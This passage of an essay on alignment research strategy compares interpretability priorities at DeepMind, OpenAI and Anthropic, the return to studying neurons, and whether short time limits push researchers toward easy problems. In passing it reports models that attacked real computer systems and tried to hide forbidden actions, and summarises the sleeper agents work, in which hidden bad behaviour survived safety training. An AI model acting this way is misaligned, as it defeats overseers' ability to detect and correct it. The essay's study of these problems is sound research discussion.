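The DeepMind team also gave up the larger ambition of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that others should keep pursuing it. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, some of it misleading, whereas a debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from today's, so a safety method that works for reasons nobody understands may stop working without warning.

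Gao agrees with DeepMind that research needs regular feedback, but thinks that aiming for full understanding can provide it. Researchers can propose a *circuit*, a small set of parts they think produces a behaviour, and then disable everything else. If the behaviour remains, the circuit is enough to produce it. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

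The main evidence is a comparison of circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. One circuit, from 2022, contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500, and it left out the model's neurons. Gao's team found circuits with only about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person could often fully understand one in a day. The newer circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test of whether the remaining parts mattered.

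However, Gao's team trained new models to have simple circuits, while the 2022 circuit came from an existing model. Randomly chosen parts of the new models are also much harder to understand than the parts in the circuits the team isolated. Gao guessed that researchers could later extend the approach to existing models.

One commenter questioned Gao's goal, arguing that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in their head, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter asked how settling for good approximate answers would differ from the pragmatic approach, but still wanted some people to do this research, partly because its results seemed more likely to apply to very different systems. Gao's argument is therefore a better reason for the field to support several approaches than for DeepMind to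 have kept most of its team on SAEs.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main aim had also been full understanding, changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to this difficulty. Models had attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Newer models were also solving more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading their written reasoning might catch fewer problems.

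Only the difficulty of the original goal is evidence against pursuing it. The other reasons were that the alternatives had become more valuable, and these could have justified moving people even if the old research had been going well. Perez left a productive project for the same kind of reason.

### The return to neurons

Meanwhile, some researchers went back to the neurons that SAEs were supposed to replace. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that the field gave up on them by mistake. In preliminary checks of one language model, Cammarata's team estimated that about 90% of neurons had one main job when positive and negative activations were counted separately. Cammarata warns against relying too heavily on this figure, which depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on how broadly a job is defined. But it is far higher than the 1.7% of neurons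 that an OpenAI project judged interpretable in 2023, even by its most generous measure.

Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAEs do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responded to both a question about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels, which seem unrelated. In both cases it was adding the name John, for the program John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. Shone, who was on an Anthropic fellowship, and Dunlap, an Anthropic employee, found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

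The field seems to have given up on neurons too early, or at least on weak evidence. Cammarata helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, and now considers it a misreading. It was the only such example the researchers showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published one. Newer models can't fully explain the change, because Shone and Dunlap studied Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024, the same month as Gemma Scope. But they also used a method for reading a model's intermediate layers that Anthropic introduced only in 2026, so another attempt in 2024 might also have failed.

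None of this counts against DeepMind's decision about SAEs. If neurons describe a model as compactly as SAEs do and need no extra training, there is less reason to spend heavily on SAEs. Neurons also have a similar weakness to SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they helped auditors find hidden behaviours. This supports Marks's view that comparison with trained classifiers is a poor test of a tool for discovery.

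The new work matters more for the decision to stop pursuing full understanding, because full understanding would be easier if most neurons were readable. But even if a person could understand every neuron a model needs for a token, there might be too many to follow at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

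## Does early stopping push research toward easy questions?

A researcher who leaves a direction after two weeks without results may well be right to leave. But if everyone decides this way, hard problems lose people faster than easy ones, and a field can end up *streetlighting*: working on questions because it is easy to make progress on them, not because they matter most. (The word comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is.)

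### How sensible choices can empty the hard problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth explains the drift toward easy questions with two imaginary newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge which one is right.

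At the end, Alice understands much better why her problem is hard. She correctly sees that she has no traction on it and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he stays. Funders keep paying him. They can see that he is producing something, although nobody can easily measure whether his work makes AI less dangerous. If these decisions are repeated across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

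Early stopping can push researchers toward easy problems even if nobody prefers easy work, and regardless of how important the hard problems are. Suppose 100 researchers start out evenly divided between hard and easy problems. After each round, 80% of those on hard problems and 20% of those on easy ones leave for lack of results, and everyone who leaves tosses a coin to choose between a hard and an easy problem next. The number working on hard problems falls to 35 after one round and about 28 after two, and eventually settles at 20. If longer rounds meant that only half of those on hard problems left each time, the number would settle at about 29.

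Wentworth offers no data, assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and concedes that the easy problems may be the right ones. Wentworth also doesn't think Alice should have stayed. Instead, Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can see a way into the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, and giving them a community of their own. On this account, a longer time limit would not have helped Alice.

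A time-box might help Carol, a third newcomer. Carol notices that tampering with a system's sensors could make failures undetectable, so nobody could learn from them. She briefly wonders whether a solution could do without accurate sensors, sees no way to start, and within seconds goes back to something easier. She later justifies this, for instance by reasoning that the easier version will still be useful. Researchers usually treat a time-box as a maximum, but Carol needs one that sets a minimum. Committing to spend two weeks on the question would keep her on it far longer than she would otherwise stay.

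Alice also learned something from her months on the problem, so they were well spent by Perez's standard, which counts an experiment as a win if the researcher learns from it. A written account of why her attempts failed could save the next person time. If funders paid for such accounts, they would weaken the selection effect without asking anyone to stay on a problem where they can't make progress.

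### Tractable work and replaceable work

A reviewer of Wentworth's post accepted that streetlighting sometimes happens, but replied that much of what the post calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. If one problem is ten times as important as another, but a year's work on it is a hundred times less likely to make a difference, the easier problem is the better choice. This reply holds for researchers who have made that comparison, but Alice and Bob did not make it.

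Leo Gao, who defends ambitious interpretability, objected to a different step, arguing that progress on a hard problem may not look like progress at the time. For years, some language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress on real understanding. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed an early paper on how models improve with scale. Gao also thinks that most work in any field is bad, often predictably, but that a field can still move fast because a few people do good work.

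Wentworth answered that in alignment, the bad work is also the work that wins attention and followers. Wentworth thought a better test was whether a result would still be relevant once someone had solved the rest of the problem. Interpretability might pass that test, Wentworth thought, and was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have. The Google DeepMind team gave up the most ambitious version of interpretability research in 2025, partly because it also thought time might be short.

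A similar dispute arose over how Perez selects projects. Sometimes Perez starts from a problem and looks for an approach. At other times Perez starts from a technique or result that looks promising, pursues it, and works out along the way which problem it might help with. Perez thinks alignment researchers underrate the second method, and has seen many junior people spend a month reading about alignment when they could have run a first experiment in an hour.

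One commenter argued that starting from what seems quick and what other people are already discussing is a recipe for mediocre work. The commenter thought this approach would reliably produce papers that get discussed, but that somebody else would probably have done something similar anyway.

Perez replied that people who don't like the resulting research should ignore the advice. The advice depends on the belief that some existing agendas are promising but short of researchers, so that a fast team could, for example, double the good work on one of them. Perez agreed that it is the wrong approach for anyone who thinks the existing agendas are poor or already get more work than they deserve. Perez has also started from a problem and worked out which experiments to run. In the *sleeper agents* project, researchers gave models hidden bad behaviour and found that safety training sometimes failed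 to remove it. A colleague first spent a week just thinking about which failures were worth demonstrating, a question that no quick experiment could answer.

Whether Perez or the commenter is right about a particular project depends on whether that line of work is short of ideas or of people to carry them out. Perez wrote before AI agents could do most of a project's engineering. Now that they can, engineering labor is less scarce, and a researcher who contributes only speed is easier to replace.

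Perez's warning signs for new projects also favour easy questions. They include a month of preparation before the first result and experiments that take more than a day. Perez would usually look for a simpler experiment that gives a similar signal, but allows that some ideas are good enough to justify the extra time. Perez's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which may have taken OpenAI's alignment team many person-months to get going. A researcher who applied the warning signs strictly would have turned down this method, which became a standard way to train chatbots.

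A commenter on *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* suggests that language-model researchers leave a problem that has bogged them down for easier gains elsewhere, which goes further than Perez does in the interview. Moving on is often good advice for one person, but if everyone in a field followed it, the field would behave like Wentworth's model with shorter rounds.

Before committing to a project, Perez often sends a two-page description to people whose judgement on AI safety Perez respects. The most relevant criticism at that stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it were extremely successful. This is a partial safeguard against favouring easy questions, because the researcher considers the project's importance before having any results to defend.

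### Discoveries with no predictable payoff

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, raised a broader objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post about pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses projects by asking how they would help advanced AI go well, and wants its work to pay off within about ten years. Ngo argued that this reasoning steers people away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He gave the examples of Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, especially before they had developed their theories. He asked readers to imagine the two considering only plans they expected to work within a decade.

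Ngo wants more research that people can tell in advance would explain something fundamental about intelligence if it worked. Ngo thinks much current work either makes models safer through engineering, without that understanding, or mainly serves to persuade politicians and company leaders. Ngo feared that pragmatic interpretability would aim at engineering but end up as persuasion. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently when tested could become part of a method for fixing them, or it could just produce better evidence that they need fixing.

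Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Shah thinks that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure of that beforehand. Ngo accepted that engineering might reduce the risk, but thought this would take luck and that such work can easily do harm. Shah agreed that it might backfire, as almost anything might, but expected it to reduce the risk substantially overall.

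Neither side offered data, and famous successes are weak evidence for Ngo's view because they leave out curiosity-driven work that failed, such as Newton's decades on alchemy. Ngo's objection is also more about how the team chooses projects than about how long it gives them. A curious researcher can set a two-week limit without any theory of how the work will help. At the end, the DeepMind team asks only for a task that confirms the insight, such as a correct prediction about the model. The objection still applies to someone with a half-formed idea, who may have no prediction to test after two weeks.

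The DeepMind team considered the worry that short time limits sacrifice breakthroughs and granted that it "might be true". Its members disagree about how much undirected research is worthwhile, though they agree that part of the field should do it. They argue that researchers already do more of it than its value justifies, because many find it the most appealing kind of work. They consider persevering easy compared with working out which ideas deserve it.

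When a problem is hard, the team recommends keeping it and trying a new approach whenever a time-box ends without results. They recommend longer time-boxes where feedback is slow and you learn little from a short trial. Under these rules, Alice could have spent a year on latent knowledge if she kept finding new approaches, but Wentworth argues that people like her don't find any.

The team also believes that many researchers persist too long with unproductive work, but it gives no figures. In a footnote, it explains that its general principles come from lessons learned over many research projects, and its own slow progress with sparse autoencoders is the best-documented of these.

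This sort of experience is lopsided because a supervisor sees every project that runs for six months and finds nothing, but never sees what a dropped project would have found in its fourth month. The field's move away from studying neurons looks like a mistake of stopping too early, and it took years to come to light. A research group could get better evidence by randomly choosing a few projects that its rule would end, continuing them anyway, and recording what happens.

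### The Assistant persona project

Such a record might include cases like the Assistant persona project, which Christina Lu led and Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic supervised. It started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character that a chatbot presents to its users. According to Google DeepMind's account, the researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before noticing that the first principal component, the direction along which their data varied most, seemed to represent the Assistant.

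They had something to measure only after that. They could test, for instance, whether keeping the model's activations high along that direction would make it better at resisting jailbreaks and less prone to strange flattery, without making it less capable.

A strict two-week limit with one two-week extension would have ended this project after four weeks, quite possibly before the discovery. The looser version, which lets researchers choose to continue if they still have ideas, would not have ended it. The DeepMind team thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the beginning. Lindsey finds such tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but is wary of focusing on them during the research.

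The DeepMind team nevertheless expects that few of its readers can work this way. Lindsey's group has early access to new models and can study private training records, so it has a good chance of stumbling on something. The team also credits the group with great research taste, a good sense of which leads to follow. That second reason is hard for anyone else to apply, since people mostly judge taste by results, and the team chose this example after it had succeeded. The first reason makes sense, but it supports relaxing the limit where discoveries are plentiful, which doesn't help someone working on a problem like Alice's.

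### What studies of scientists add

*Incentives and Creativity*, an economics paper by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), examines what happens when funders tolerate early failure. It compares 73 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes, who typically depended on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI funds a person for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and goals fixed in advance, and are hard to renew after a failure.

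The economists weighted the comparison group to resemble the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time. They estimated that HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

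The HHMI study supports the idea that breakthroughs need tolerance of failure, although HHMI also gave its scientists money and prestige, and chose people it expected to do well. The study doesn't test short time-boxes, because HHMI protected the scientists' funding and left them free to drop any project. A researcher with five years of secure funding can abandon an idea every two weeks, and may find that easier because no single idea has to succeed. The study is better evidence about how funders should treat Alice than about when she should give up on a problem.

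Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how well papers are cited when scientists change research direction. For about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, they compared the journals each paper cited with those its authors had cited in the previous three years, and treated a larger difference as a larger pivot. Among the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% reached the top 5% for citations in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the most distant papers. The penalty has grown over five decades, and it also affected scientists who moved into research on COVID-19.

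That is a reason to prefer a new approach to the same problem over a new problem, and to be cautious about leaving work on latent knowledge for governance. But this study doesn't test time limits either. A change of method on one problem would barely count as a pivot on its measure, and data on published papers leave out the projects that people dropped. The comparison also can't show how well the scientists who moved would have done by staying, since some may have left areas that had few promising questions left.

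Both studies also judge research mainly by citations, which measure attention. If attention goes to easy work, as Wentworth believes, citations would make Bob look like the better scientist.

### How to persist with a hard problem

*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (tsvibt, November 2025) offers advice for people who decide to stay. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. The author spent about a decade on these problems and presents the advice as a personal view, without evidence.

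Much of Tsvibt's advice to newcomers is about failing often. Tsvibt suggests that they propose a complete design for a safe and useful AGI, look for the fundamental reason it can't work, and do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, with published proposals as well as their own. Starting with complete designs is better than starting with components, because someone working on a component can easily push the difficulty into another part of the system without noticing.

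After each failure, the researcher should form a general claim, such as that no proposal can work without a certain property, and then try to refute that claim too. For example, someone who decides that studying neurons is too indirect a way to understand human thought could ask whether every indirect method has the same drawback, including interpretability research on neural networks. Such broad claims will often be wrong, but they give the researcher something to test and a reason to question basic assumptions before years of work depend on them.

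This is close to failing fast, since the researcher drops proposals quickly and keeps the problem. But the DeepMind team would want evidence from a measurable task, while tsvibt thinks that sticking to neat empirical or mathematical questions will keep people on what is easy to study. Without a measurable task, it is hard to know whether someone who has broken twenty proposals has learned why the problem is hard or just started with bad proposals. One check is to ask a colleague who disagrees with the general claims to try to build a counterexample.

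Tsvibt acknowledges that the hard problems attract less funding, mentorship and collaboration, so it can make sense to do some more conventional work alongside them and to keep as many ways of leaving open as possible. Someone who doesn't want to accept these disadvantages can say so, which tsvibt considers much better than taking a job near the problem and coming to believe that the job addresses the hard part.
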